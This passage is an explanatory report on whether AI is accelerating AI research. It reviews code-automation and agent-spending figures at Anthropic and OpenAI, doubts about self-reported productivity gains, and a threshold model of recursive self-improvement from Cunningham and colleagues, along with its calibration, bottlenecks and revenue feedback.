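- At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025.
- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision went from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, but used its own models to rate how far each was automated.
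- At OpenAI, the share of research computing devoted to running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

None of these measures how fast AI itself is improving. Lines of code can multiply without any new discovery, and spending on agents measures only their cost. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

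Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described could reconcile these results. If writing code took half of a lab's time and became eight times as fast, the whole process would become only 1.8 times as fast.

People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though even economists who use this figure think it is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains. An earlier METR experiment timed experienced programmers at work and found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down.

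### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to turn such figures into a test. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. In their simplest calculation, it does so if

r · a · b > 1

Here b is how strongly more efficient algorithms raise AI capability, and a is how strongly higher capability raises research effort. Capability was measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

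On past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to b = 6.5. Here r is taken to be 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. With r = 1, research effort must double whenever efficiency doubles, or progress will slow down. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, so each point must add about 15% to it.

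To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave researchers no benefit and that AI now makes them four times as productive, which is what Anthropic's staff believed. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only about half, so the feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating. Since the fourfold figure is probably too high, the true gain may be well below 9% per point.

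However, 9% is an average, and the gains probably came mostly from the later models. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 15%, right at the threshold. The result depends just as much on r. If r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's value for language models, instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 8%, and 9% would be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise thought the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

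Even if progress crosses the threshold, it may fall back below it. Suppose that half the computing for a new model goes on one stage of training and half on another, and that AI researchers can improve only the second stage. Each time they double its efficiency, they halve the computing it needs, so the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, but never below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most with work that computers can check quickly. For the same reason, they think an acceleration is more likely to begin in fields like programming and mathematics than in everything at once.

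Their simple calculation also leaves out revenue. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI better again. This feedback could sustain an acceleration even if software alone couldn't, but it would be slower because companies have to build data centres and power them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

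Better data would narrow these estimates. Tadepalli calculated that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and asked the companies to publish it.
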